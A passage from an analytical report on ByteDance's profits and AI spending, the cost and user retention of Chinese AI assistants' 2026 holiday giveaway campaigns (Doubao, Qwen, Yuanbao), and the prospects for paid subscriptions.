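Net and operating margins differ, and small changes in the rounded figures would shift these results. ByteDance's margin may also vary by season, since the main shopping festivals fall in the second half of the year.

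Bloomberg's figures are hard to fit into this pattern. If ByteDance earned about $21 billion in the first half and $40 billion by the end of September, it earned $19 billion in the third quarter. The Information's total of $42 billion would then leave only $2 billion for the fourth. A drop that sudden is possible but unlikely, especially since Bloomberg repeated its $50 billion figure after the year had ended. More likely, Bloomberg's sources counted something that The Information's left out, such as investment gains, or left out a cost that The Information's included.

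The $42 billion figure is the best available measure of how the business performed, because it fits both the reported revenue and the earlier margins. But it also comes from unnamed people, who may have seen numbers that ByteDance had already adjusted in its own favour.

### The disclosures that would settle it

ByteDance could resolve most of the dispute by publishing its IFRS income statements for 2024 and 2025 together. Operating profit would show how much the business itself had gained or lost. The change in the value of preferred shares would show whether Li was right about the main cause, and a separate figure for staff options would let readers decide whether to count them. To repeat the calculation above without guessing, investors would also need the number of preferred shares and the value ByteDance gave them at the end of each year.

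Quarterly figures would help reconcile Bloomberg's $40 billion for nine months with The Information's $42 billion for twelve. A list of one-off items would also help, because ByteDance was then arranging to give up control of part of TikTok's US business and might have written down its value.

ByteDance would have to disclose most of this information to list on a stock market, but it put its plans to list on hold after Chinese officials told it to deal with data-security risks. Its shareholders may already have enough information to answer the question, and so may its staff, if ByteDance still sends them reports like the one for 2021.

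## How much of ByteDance's AI spending went on winning users

Most of the AI spending that outsiders can trace went on chips and data centres, and the known cost of promoting Doubao is small by comparison. But ByteDance also pays for the computing behind every free answer, and nobody outside the company knows what that costs.

### Where the money went

ByteDance's capital expenditure, its spending on lasting assets such as chips and data centres, was an estimated 80 billion yuan in 2024. That nearly matched the combined total for Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*. ByteDance's capital expenditure rose to about 150 billion yuan ($21 billion) in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025).

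More than half of the 2025 spending may have gone to Nvidia. DigiBanglaTech's *ByteDance Plans $14.3bn AI Chip Investment in 2026* (2026) cites a Reuters estimate that ByteDance spent around 85 billion yuan on Nvidia's AI chips that year. The figure is uncertain because the Financial Times gave the same 85 billion yuan as ByteDance's budget for AI processors in 2026. Both could be right, or one of the reports may have the wrong year.

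ByteDance also spends billions of dollars leasing computing capacity overseas, according to The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*. In China, it uses about a fifth of the country's data-centre capacity and leases most of that from other operators, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). Much of this capacity presumably serves Douyin's videos rather than AI assistants.

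The table gives the best available figure for each kind of spending.

| Spending | 2025 | 2026 | When it reduces profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | About 85 billion yuan, Nvidia only | 85–100 billion yuan in the first plans | Over several years |
| Data centres and other equipment | About 65 billion yuan, if the other estimates are right | About 75 billion yuan in the first plan | Over several years |
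| Rented computing | Billions of dollars overseas, total unknown | Unknown | As ByteDance uses it |
| Model research and staff | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly at once |
| Inference for free users | Unknown | Unknown | Through chips, rent and electricity |
| Promotion of Doubao | Unknown, probably under 12 billion yuan | 1.5–2 billion yuan for the holiday campaign, the rest unknown | At once |

The rows overlap, so they don't add up to a total. ByteDance can use the same chip to answer Doubao users' questions and to train new models, but it counts the chip's price once, as capital expenditure. The last published figure for research and development was $14.6 billion in 2021, before Doubao existed, and it covered the whole company.

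Some of the infrastructure is also far from Doubao's users, who are mostly in China. ByteDance is expanding a $25 billion project in Thailand and adding a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. These could serve TikTok, run ByteDance's overseas AI apps or train models.

### How each cost reaches profit

When ByteDance pays for advertising, salaries or rented servers, the whole cost reduces that year's profit. It pays upfront for servers it buys, but spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them. Each year's share is called depreciation.

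Suppose a company buys $20 billion of servers on 1 January 2025, starts using them that day and expects them to last five years and then be worth nothing. It has $20 billion less cash, but the purchase reduces its 2025 profit by only $4 billion. The servers then reduce profit by $4 billion in each of the next four years, even if the company buys nothing more.

If it keeps buying, the charges accumulate. The table continues the example with two possible budgets for 2026, which roughly match two of the plans that news outlets have reported for ByteDance. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

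| | Cash paid that year | Charge for 2025 servers | Charge for 2026 servers | Total charge against profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 4 | – | 4 |
| 2026, smaller budget | 30 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2026, larger budget | 70 | 4 | 14 | 18 |

The real charges would be lower at first, because companies buy equipment throughout the year and buildings last much longer than chips. If the chips became obsolete after three years instead of five, the annual charge for the 2025 servers would rise to $6.7 billion.

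This arithmetic does not fit easily with the usual explanation for the reported fall in ByteDance's 2025 profit. Yang's source blamed heavy spending in the second half of the year on AI chips, model development and computing infrastructure. But servers that went into use on 1 October would have reduced 2025 profit by only a twentieth of their price. Even if ByteDance had bought all $21 billion of its 2025 equipment on 1 January, that would have reduced profit by about $4 billion, while Yicai's estimate implies a fall of $24 billion. The other $20 billion would have had to come from costs that are deducted immediately, such as salaries and rented computing, unless most of it came from the preferred-share accounting that Li Liang described.

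### The holiday campaign against the fall in profit

Doubao's February 2026 holiday campaign came too late to reduce 2025 profit. ByteDance had arranged its place in the Spring Festival Gala by December and may have paid some of the money then, but companies normally record the cost of a prepaid sponsorship when the show takes place.

The campaign was also too small, at 1.5 to 2 billion yuan ($220 million to $290 million) by DataEye's estimate.

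| Compared with | Amount | Campaign as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in 2025 profit, by Yicai's estimate | $24 billion | About 1% |
| Capital expenditure in 2025 | 150 billion yuan | 1.0–1.3% |
| Highest reported budget for 2026 | $70 billion | 0.3–0.4% |
| Net profit in the first half of 2026 | $20 billion | 1.1–1.5% |

Comparing the campaign with capital expenditure understates its effect on profit, because companies deduct promotion in full right away but spread the cost of servers over several years. If ByteDance depreciates its 2025 purchases over five years, they cost it 30 billion yuan a year. The campaign equals 5% to 7% of that, which is noticeable but far from the main expense.

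ByteDance spent money promoting Doubao in 2025, and that spending belongs in its accounts for the year. Doubao's marketing reportedly cost little compared with that of ByteDance's other big apps. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025) attributes this partly to users sent from Douyin and the news app Toutiao. ByteDance could have sold some of the promotional space in those apps to advertisers, so promoting Doubao cost more than its marketing bill.

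Tencent's spending on its Yuanbao app gives a rough upper limit for what ByteDance spent promoting Doubao. If ByteDance had spent all year at the rate Pandaily reported for Yuanbao in early 2025, the total would have been nearly 12 billion yuan (about $1.7 billion), or 7% of the fall in profit that Yicai estimated. ByteDance probably spent much less, because Doubao ran half as many advertisements as Yuanbao in March 2025, by DataEye's count.

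### Free use as a subsidy

Critics of the contest can reasonably reply that a free answer is a gift to the user, just as a voucher is. On this view, the cost of winning users includes the computing they consume, most of which isn't counted as marketing.

Marketing and computing costs are hard to separate at OpenAI too. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study of the economics of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) lowered their estimate of sales and marketing spending after taking out the computing used to serve free users.

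ByteDance reports how many tokens its Doubao models process each day. That number has grown about 1,500-fold in the two years since the models launched in May 2024. The first and last figures in the table come from 李 (2026), *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*, and the December 2025 figure comes from TechNode.

| Date | Tokens a day |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 0.12 trillion |
| March 2025 | 12.7 trillion |
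| September 2025 | More than 30 trillion |
| December 2025 | More than 50 trillion |
| Early April 2026 | More than 120 trillion |
| June 2026 | More than 180 trillion |

In October 2025, Google was processing 43 trillion tokens a day and ByteDance just over 30 trillion, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025).

These totals include much more than the free app. Businesses pay to use the same models through Volcano Engine, and ByteDance builds them into its own products. Public-cloud customers in China used 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, and Volcano Engine supplied 49.5% of them, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Volcano Engine's share comes to about 2.6 trillion tokens a day. Judging by the figures in the table, ByteDance's total probably averaged around 25 trillion a day that year, so cloud customers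 accounted for only about a tenth of it.

The other nine tenths went to the Doubao app, AI features in apps such as Douyin, and ByteDance's own staff. No published figure gives the share of each. The free Doubao app probably took a large part, but the cloud figure isn't enough to work out how much.

The balance may have shifted in 2026. The app had about 100 million daily users in December 2025 and more than 200 million by the middle of 2026. Even if those users had generated every token in December, doubling their number would have raised the total only to about 100 trillion, but it reached 180 trillion. People must have been using the app more heavily, or use by businesses and ByteDance's other products must have grown faster than use of the app. Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, credited programming tools, AI agents and video generation. The number of companies using more than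 a trillion tokens a year on Volcano Engine rose from 100 to more than 200 in six months. Those customers pay, so their use is not a subsidy in the same sense.

### What the free answers might cost

ByteDance's prices allow a rough estimate of the cost. Its Doubao 2.1 Pro model costs business customers about 1.96 yuan per million tokens for programming and agent work, according to 张 in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*. The price is low because such work involves sending the model the same text repeatedly, and ByteDance charges much less for repeated text. Ordinary conversations repeat less, which would make them more expensive, but a free app can use a smaller, cheaper model.

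At that price, all the tokens that did not go to cloud customers in 2025 would have been worth about 16 billion yuan, or $2.3 billion. Computing was probably more expensive in 2025 than in mid-2026, and ByteDance may sell to businesses below cost. Tripling the figure to allow for both gives about $7 billion. That is less than a third of the $24 billion fall that Yicai estimated, and some of the $7 billion paid for things other than the free app.

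The cost of free answers could, however, explain much of the smaller decline that Li conceded, which was probably $2 billion to $6 billion in the second half of 2025. Daily use of the models rose about fourfold between March and December, so computing probably cost much more in the second half of the year than in the first.

By the same method, 180 trillion tokens a day at 1.96 yuan per million would cost 353 million yuan a day, so six days of computing would cost more than the whole holiday campaign. That estimate is too high if ByteDance's own costs are well below its prices. But even if its costs are only a tenth of its prices and the free app uses only half the tokens, computing for the app would cost about 18 million yuan a day and pass 2 billion yuan in under four months.

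ByteDance earns back hardly any of this spending from users. Its Doubao app was earning less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from shopping commissions, according to a LatePost report cited in 凤凰网's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026).

So the critics are right that the free service is the expensive part of the contest. But ByteDance stops spending money on people once they stop using Doubao, whereas a voucher for a free cup of tea costs the company the full price of the tea even if the customer never returns. A large computing bill at least means that people are using the product.

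ByteDance would have needed huge numbers of chips even without a free assistant, because it also wanted to build leading models, sell them to businesses and improve Douyin's recommendations. In November 2026 Zhang Yiming told ByteDance's AI staff that the company could compete with Anthropic and OpenAI at the frontier, though not before 2029 or 2030, according to 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026). Zhang was especially concerned about data, because the set used to train ByteDance's main language model was several orders of magnitude smaller than its leading rivals'. These priorities are about building models, and more users would help with that only indirectly.

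### The spending plans for 2026

ByteDance raised its 2026 budget several times before the middle of the year. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the preliminary plan was for 160 billion yuan ($23 billion), barely more than the year before. Company sources said ByteDance might spend more if it could get better chips. The United States had eased its restrictions on Nvidia's H200, but China had not yet let its companies buy the chip.

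By May, ByteDance's 2026 capital spending plan exceeded 200 billion yuan ($30 billion), according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). One of Feng's sources attributed the increase to a growing commitment to AI and the rising price of memory chips. Part of the increase would therefore cover higher prices rather than extra computing. ByteDance also planned to spend a larger share of the budget on Chinese chips.

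Later that month Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was discussing spending as much as $70 billion, and would pay for much of it out of its 2025 profit. Bloomberg called this more than double the previous year's spending. It would be more than triple the Financial Times figure of $21 billion for 2025, so Bloomberg's sources may have counted more kinds of spending, or the Financial Times figure may be too low. The plan was still at the centre of ByteDance's AI strategy in November, but $70 billion is an upper limit, and no outlet has reported how much of it the company has spent.

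Rivals were raising their spending too. Alibaba's capital expenditure came to more than 118 billion yuan in the second and third quarters of 2026, and 饶 reports that Alibaba does not expect to bring in more cash than it spends until the second half of 2028. The research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Their AI laboratories' revenue would cover less than 8% of that, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). The 932 billion yuan excludes spending by ByteDance, which is unlisted.

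### The loan

In September 2026 ByteDance arranged a loan of $29.6 billion, its largest ever. It had planned to borrow $20 billion but raised the amount when banks offered more than $30 billion, according to 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*. The loan runs for three years, and ByteDance can extend it to five. Its stated purpose is general corporate use, so the link to AI is inferred, though reasonable given the size of ByteDance's spending plans. In March ByteDance had also agreed to sell its games studio Moonton for more than $6 billion.

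The loan's terms are among the best any Chinese technology company has had on this kind of borrowing. ByteDance pays 0.68 percentage points above the standard dollar benchmark rate, compared with 0.85 points on its earlier overseas borrowing. Banks that lend on this scale normally see a company's accounts, and these lenders evidently did not see the 2025 results as a sign of financial trouble. Even so, the 0.68 points add about $200 million a year to the benchmark interest, close to the low estimate for the cost of Doubao's whole holiday campaign.

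### Profit in the first half of 2026

ByteDance made a net profit of about $20 billion in the first half of 2026, down by a single-digit percentage from a year earlier, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Revenue rose by around 30% to $120 billion, slightly more than Meta's $117 billion. According to 凤凰网, net profit was about 16.7% of revenue, down from 21% in 2024.

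Costs therefore rose by much more than profit fell. At the 22–24% margin that ByteDance probably earned in the first half of 2025, revenue of $120 billion would have produced a profit of $26 billion to $29 billion. Actual profit was $6 billion to $9 billion lower.

The holiday campaign does count in this half-year, and it could explain roughly 3% to 5% of the shortfall. Depreciation probably mattered far more. Depreciated over five years, the equipment ByteDance bought in 2025 would cost about $2 billion every six months. Purchases in early 2026 might have added another $1 billion to $2 billion, depending on how fast it was spending. Staff, rented computing, electricity and anything unrelated to AI would account for the remaining several billion dollars.

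Other events may also have affected ByteDance's profit. In January it sold 80% of TikTok's US data-security business to an American-controlled joint venture, and TikTok then started what sounds like an expensive push to bring established brands onto its US shopping service. 董 still calls AI spending the direct cause of the pressure on profit. The timing fits, because a large increase in server purchases in 2025 should reduce profit more in 2026 than in 2025.

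The pressure is likely to grow. 丁 cites reports that ByteDance could invest up to $100 billion in AI in 2027 if business stays good. On the five-year schedule, that would eventually add $20 billion a year in depreciation, as much as the company earned in the first half of 2026. How ByteDance would spend the money is less certain. In December, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026).

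## Whether the new users stayed

Doubao has grown well past its holiday peak. Qwen kept a minority of the daily users it gained, and Yuanbao lost nearly all of those it gained. The ranking is fairly secure, but the numbers come from outside estimates that sometimes differ by a factor of three. The companies released only scattered counts of their own, and Michigan Public noted that Alibaba gave no daily figure for Qwen.

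Almost all the published figures are also counts of active users, not retention rates. If ten million holiday users leave and ten million others arrive, the count stays the same.

### Daily users before, during and after the holiday

The AICPB figures in the table come from Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* (2026). Most of the others come from a Morgan Stanley review described in Wallstreetcn's *Spring Festival AI Battle Review* (2026). The review's peaks for Qwen and Doubao match QuestMobile's, so the bank probably used QuestMobile's data throughout. The September counts are QuestMobile's own, as reported in 杨's *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (2026).

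| App | Tracker | Before | Peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | QuestMobile | 84 million | 144.5 million, 16 February | 181 million, 30 September |
| Doubao | AICPB | About 25 million | Over 100 million, 16 February | Lower, no figure |
| Qwen | QuestMobile | About 17 million | 73.5 million, 7 February | 29 million, 30 September |
| Qwen | AICPB | Under 10 million | 30 million, 16 February | 22 million, 21 February |
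| Yuanbao | QuestMobile | About 7 million | 40.5 million | Almost back to the January level |
| Yuanbao | AICPB | 20 million | 50 million, 16 February | Largest fall of the three |

AICPB's numbers are much lower than QuestMobile's for Doubao and Qwen but higher for Yuanbao, so no single correction would make the two sets match. The gaps are larger than differences in samples and methods usually produce. Qwen almost matched Doubao's 78.7 million users on 7 February in QuestMobile's data, according to Caixin Global, but had the lowest peak of the three apps in AICPB's.

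QuestMobile's figures fit the other evidence better. Doubao had reportedly passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with AICPB's 25 million in early February. Qwen customers placed about 120 million orders in the first seven days of Alibaba's campaign, or about 17 million a day. If Qwen never had more than 30 million daily users, more than half of them would have had to order every day. QuestMobile puts the peak on the campaign's second day, when demand was overwhelming the app, while AICPB puts it more than a week later.

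The trackers differ more on the size of Qwen's success than on the ranking of the apps. AICPB's figures imply that on 21 February Qwen still had about 60% of the daily users it had added by its peak, while QuestMobile's figures imply about 21% on 30 September. Much of that difference comes from the dates, because on 21 February the holiday was not over and people could still spend their vouchers.

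AICPB concluded that Qwen had "the strongest retention" because it concentrated on practical, everyday uses. Its data support the comparison with the other two apps at that date but cannot support the explanation, since customers with unspent vouchers had a reason to come back however useful the assistant was.

### What Morgan Stanley found

Morgan Stanley compared the apps on how many daily users they gained, how many minutes each user spent in the app, and how far traffic fell after the peak. Doubao came first on daily users, followed by Qwen and then Yuanbao.

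The average time users spent in the app fell for all three. Doubao's fell the least, by 15%, from its usual 10.2 minutes a day to 8.7 in the week of 16 to 22 February. Yuanbao's fell 32% from January, to about 6.5 minutes over three weeks of February. Qwen's fell by about half, from 6.3 minutes before the campaign to a low of 3.

Morgan Stanley took Qwen's drop as a sign that people had come for the coupons. A rough calculation supports this, as it suggests the extra users stayed about long enough to order a tea. If the low of 3 minutes came on the day of the peak, and Qwen's 17 million existing users kept spending 6.3 minutes a day, the 56.5 million extra users would have averaged only 2 minutes each.

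But Alibaba wanted Qwen to make purchases quick, so time spent is a harsh test for a shopping assistant. The holiday may also have reduced use, since people had less work and homework to ask about.

After the peak, Yuanbao lost almost all the users it had gained. Doubao settled above its earlier level, which Morgan Stanley took as evidence that the Gala had brought in some lasting users. Qwen's daily user count stayed far above where it had started, but the bank warned that this might be because Alibaba had repeatedly extended the vouchers.

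That warning matters because Wallstreetcn published its review on 3 March, when people could still spend Alibaba's vouchers, some of which lasted until the end of April. The review could show that Yuanbao's users had left, but it came too early to show whether Qwen's would stay.

### The claim that only 12 to 13% stayed

Chinascope's *Massive Lunar New Year Promotions Boost Chinese AI Apps* gives an estimated 30-day retention rate of about 12 to 13% and says more than 80% of users left once the incentives ended. It took this from an Epoch Times article of 28 February 2026 and attributes it only to "industry data", without naming a data firm or explaining which users the estimate covers or whether it is an average across several apps.

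The figure is too early to show how many of the campaigns' new users stayed for 30 days. Tencent's campaign, the first of the three, began on 1 February, and even someone who joined Yuanbao that day could not have reached the 30-day mark until 3 March. The figure must be a forecast, a rate for people who joined before these campaigns, or a mistake.

Chinascope also puts the companies' spending at tens of billions of yuan, several times the highest detailed estimates. The 12% retention figure is not evidence of how many users stayed, although a rate that low would not be surprising for people who came for a free drink.

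### Monthly users through September

QuestMobile's monthly counts cover a longer period and give a more favourable picture of Qwen. The figures below are in millions of users.

| App | September 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 172 | 345 | 368 | 382 | 419 |
| Qwen | – | 166 | 162 | 167 | 158 |
| DeepSeek | 145 | 127 | 127 | 130 | 123 |
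| Yuanbao | About 33 | – | About 53 | – | – |

The 2025 figures are from Parameter, a news site, and the March figures are from 新浪网's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026). The May figures appeared in June in TMTPost's *字节算力承压、腾讯两头下注* (2026), which also reported that the four apps together had more than 710 million users. Subtracting the other three apps' users leaves about 53 million for Yuanbao.

The figures in the June column are almost certainly from June, although TechNode dates them to May. TechNode reports that Doubao gained 13.78 million users in June, and adding those to May's 368 million gives 382 million. *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026) also dates the matching total of 499 million users for all AI-native apps to June.

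May was the first full month in which nobody could use a holiday voucher, so it is a better test of Qwen than March. The app had 162 million users in May, 4 million fewer than in March. That is a small decline for a product that had just lost its main incentive, though TMTPost saw it as a warning sign because it was the largest among the leading apps. By September the number of users had fallen by another 4 million. QuestMobile's annual growth rate for May, 5,303%, is a poor measure of the campaign's effect, since it implies that Qwen's predecessor had only about 3 million users a year before.

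However, Qwen's monthly count overstates its regular use, because most of the people counted use it only occasionally. On 30 September, Qwen's daily users were 18% of its monthly total, compared with 43% for Doubao.

每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026) gives QuestMobile's figures for how often people used each app in September. Doubao's users averaged 72 uses a month, DeepSeek's about 65, Yuanbao's 38.7, Kimi's 26.2 and Qwen's fewer than 20. Multiplying these by each app's monthly users gives about 30 billion uses for Doubao, 8 billion for DeepSeek and at most 3.2 billion for Qwen. DeepSeek had fewer monthly users than Qwen and no comparable giveaway, yet in total people used it at least two and a half times as much.

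Yuanbao's remaining users, by contrast, opened it about twice as often as Qwen's did, which suggests that those who left were mostly casual users. But Yuanbao started with fewer users, and QuestMobile's reported figures for September do not include its monthly total.

QuestMobile argues that the contest over user numbers is nearly over and that companies now compete on how often people use their apps. But Doubao gained 37 million monthly users between June and September, while uses per person fell by 6.1% and time per person by 7.8%. As it spreads, Doubao may be attracting lighter users, much as the giveaways did.

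Another tracker, Xsignal, found the same broad pattern with higher numbers, partly because it counts web use as well as app use, at least for Doubao. 杜 and 罗 (2026) report in *AI App半年考* that Qwen rose from 72 million monthly users in January to 322 million in February, then fell to between 170 and 190 million before passing 200 million again in June. They conclude that some of the new users stayed, since Qwen still had almost three times as many monthly users as in January.

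The recovery did not last. *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026) reports that Qwen's monthly users fell by 14.55% to 177 million in July, which left it with about 42% of its February gain. On QuestMobile's daily figures, it had kept 21% by the end of September. The difference is consistent with many people opening the app only once or twice a month.

Xsignal put Yuanbao at 79 million monthly users in June, nearly 40% below its February high. Tencent itself had counted 114 million during the campaign. 杜 and 罗 see the decline as evidence against the red envelopes, not against Tencent's AI business as a whole. Tencent had meanwhile turned its attention to WorkBuddy, its office assistant, which had 32 million monthly users in September by QuestMobile's count. Some of Yuanbao's losses may therefore reflect a change in what Tencent promoted.

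### How much of the change came from the giveaways

DeepSeek is a rough guide to what might have happened without them. Its monthly users fell by 15% between September 2025 and September 2026, while Doubao's more than doubled. Yuanbao's rose by about 60% between September 2025 and May 2026. If they had changed by the same percentage as DeepSeek's over that period, Yuanbao would have had about 29 million users in May, 24 million fewer than it did.

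The comparison with DeepSeek is weak evidence. TMTPost suggests that the users DeepSeek lost were mainly people who had tried it out of curiosity during its surge in early 2025. Yuanbao and Qwen had no similar group of users to lose. DeepSeek may also have lost users to its rivals' giveaways, which would make the rivals' gains look larger than they would against an app the giveaways hadn't affected.

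New models also affected user numbers. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April, and its monthly users hit their highest level of the half-year that month, according to Xsignal. They fell in May, and in July they dropped another 15.9% to 139 million. Kimi gained 16 million monthly users in July, a 62% rise, after Moonshot AI released its K3 model. Kimi grew without a holiday campaign, and demand was so strong that the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions.

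Doubao is the hardest case to explain, because the Gala, the prizes and its new models all came in the same week. Diandian credits much of its growth after the holiday to one of those models, Seedance 2.0. But Jimeng, ByteDance's video-making app, also offered Seedance 2.0, and its monthly users rose by just 3% in February, according to Sensor Tower data cited in *Monthly App Tracker*, a report from the investment bank Nomura (Shi and Guo, 2026). Half a month of data from a specialist app is not conclusive for Doubao, but it gives some reason to doubt that Seedance 2.0 alone explains the growth.

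More people were also taking up AI assistants regardless of the holiday campaigns. QuestMobile counted 546 million monthly users of AI-native apps in September 2026, 82% more than a year earlier. Doubao added 74 million between March and September with no comparable campaign. At that pace, it would probably have passed its holiday peak during 2026 even without the Gala.

Qwen was growing before its vouchers as well. Shi and Guo put its daily users at 5.7 million in January, using QuestMobile data, while Morgan Stanley's starting point was about 17 million. If the first figure is a monthly average and the second a count from early February, Qwen roughly tripled within weeks, before the vouchers were available. Alibaba had connected it to more of its services in mid-January. Even so, a jump of more than 50 million within days of the vouchers' launch is far too large and sudden to be ordinary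 growth. Zhu (2026), in *China's AI app market*, also found that Qwen grew faster than the other leading apps between January and March.

### The cost of each added daily user

A campaign's budget divided by the increase in daily users that remained on a stated date gives a rough cost per added user. For Qwen, the table uses both the announced budget of 3 billion yuan and Morgan Stanley's estimate of 5 billion for the vouchers, and for Yuanbao it uses the announced 1 billion.

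| App and date | Tracker | Added daily users | Cost each, announced budget | Cost each, 5 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, peak on 7 February | QuestMobile | 56.5 million | 53 yuan | 88 yuan |
| Qwen, February as a whole | QuestMobile | 32.7 million | 92 yuan | 153 yuan |
| Qwen, 30 September | QuestMobile | 12 million | 250 yuan | 417 yuan |
| Qwen, peak on 16 February | AICPB | 20 million | 150 yuan | 250 yuan |
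| Qwen, 21 February | AICPB | 12 million | 250 yuan | 417 yuan |
| Yuanbao, peak | QuestMobile | 33.5 million | 30 yuan | – |
| Yuanbao, February as a whole | QuestMobile | 10.2 million | 98 yuan | – |
| Yuanbao, peak on 16 February | AICPB | 30 million | 33 yuan | – |

The cost per Qwen user ranges from 53 to 417 yuan ($8 to $61), depending on the tracker and the date. At the peak, estimates differ almost threefold between trackers. Using QuestMobile's data alone, the cost is almost five times as high on 30 September as on 7 February.

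AICPB's figure for 21 February matches QuestMobile's for September only by coincidence, since the dates are seven months apart and the two firms disagree about almost everything in between. AICPB's cost figures are upper limits, because it said only that Qwen started with fewer than 10 million users.

The September figure is the most useful because all the vouchers had expired, but it depends heavily on the starting point. Measured from 17 million daily users, each one Qwen had added by 30 September cost Alibaba 250 yuan on the announced budget, equivalent to ten free teas, or 417 yuan on the higher estimate. Measured from January's 5.7 million, Qwen had added 23.3 million, at 129 or 215 yuan each. The first range is fairer because the lower starting point credits the vouchers with growth that came before them.

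Yuanbao's added users cost the least at the peak, about 30 yuan each, but may have ended up costing the most per user who stayed. Nobody has published a count of its daily users from later in the year. If one million of the added users remained after the campaign, each cost 1,000 yuan, and if three million did, each cost 333 yuan. If the number of daily users returned to its January level, as Morgan Stanley's review suggests, the campaign brought no lasting gain in daily users.

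The campaign looks cheaper when measured by monthly users. Yuanbao had about 20 million more of them in May 2026 than in September 2025, which works out at 50 yuan for each additional user. But that increase includes people who joined between September and January, before Tencent handed out any red envelopes.

Baidu mainly wanted people to use Ernie inside its search app, so it is unfair to judge the company by its separate Ernie app. That app's average number of daily users rose by only 0.1 million in February, to 0.69 million, according to Shi and Guo. Measured against that increase, Baidu's 500 million yuan comes to 5,000 yuan for each added user, which makes its result look the worst of all.

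All these prices are based on the assumption that the campaigns caused the whole increase. If a quarter of the 12 million daily users Qwen had added by September would have come anyway, the cost of each of the others, based on the announced budget, rises from 250 to 333 yuan. Alibaba also kept advertising Qwen after the holiday, and including that spending would raise the price further.

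## Whether the users can be made to pay

Published figures up to November 2026 suggest that China's AI companies earn very little from users of their free assistants. Most of their AI income comes from businesses and, since the summer, from office workers.

### Doubao's paid plans

ByteDance quietly added three monthly plans to Doubao's page in Apple's App Store on 4 May 2026: standard at 68 yuan (about $10), enhanced at 200 yuan and professional at 500 yuan ($73). According to 每日新闻摘录's *豆包开启“收费”，对国产AI大模型意味着什么？* (2026), ByteDance intended to open the paid features in late June and build up shopping in the third quarter, but set no year-end target for the number of paying users.

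Many users noticed only that something free suddenly had a price. By early June the topic had drawn more than 330 million views on Weibo. People complained that Doubao did nothing new for the money, and joked about a "Doubao personality" that readily admits its mistakes but never corrects them.

On 3 June ByteDance announced that a professional version would cover software development, data analysis and financial analysis. Basic functions would stay free permanently, according to TMTPost's *豆包启动分层付费，中国AI助手告别免费粗放时代* (2026). ByteDance could still limit how much people use those functions, as Kimi already does for users who don't pay.

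The anger does not seem to have driven many people away, since Doubao's monthly users rose from 345 million in March to 419 million in September. But people could keep using Doubao for free, so the growth does not show how many would pay. ByteDance does not appear to have published its number of subscribers.

If 1% of Doubao's 345 million monthly users paid the lowest price, it would have 3.45 million subscribers. At 68 yuan a month, or 816 yuan a year, they would bring in 2.8 billion yuan (about $420 million). ByteDance's initial AI budget for 2026 was 160 billion yuan, according to Caixin Global (2026), so the subscription revenue would equal less than 2% of it. Matching the budget would require 196 million subscribers, or 57% of users.

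A fairer test is whether subscriptions could cover the cost of answering users. One industry estimate put the cost of inference for Doubao's models at close to 1 billion yuan a month in the spring, when they were processing 120 trillion tokens a day. About 4.3% of users would have to buy the cheapest plan to cover that.

The estimate implies a cost of 0.28 yuan per million tokens, a seventh of what ByteDance charges businesses for programming and agent work, so the real cost could be much higher. Subscribers also raise the total, because people who pay tend to use more. In The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026), Li Boxun of the computing company Infinigence AI says an average exchange with a model now takes more than 50,000 tokens. At ByteDance's business price, 68 yuan a month would pay for about 700 such exchanges.

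### What other subscriptions have earned

Other companies' experience gives some idea of how many people might pay. 张 (2026) summarises the fullest account, a report by the research group Epoch AI, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Most of the prices and results below come from there or from TMTPost.

| Product (company) | Monthly price | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 68, 200 or 500 yuan | No published count of subscribers |
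| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 49, 99 or 199 yuan | Closed to new subscribers when demand surged in July 2026 |
| Ernie (Baidu) | 49.9 yuan from 2023 | Free again in 2025 |
| Hailuo video (MiniMax) | From about 55 yuan | About 6% of users of MiniMax's apps paid in the first nine months of 2025 |
| ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI) | $20, or about 135 yuan | About 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid in 2025 |

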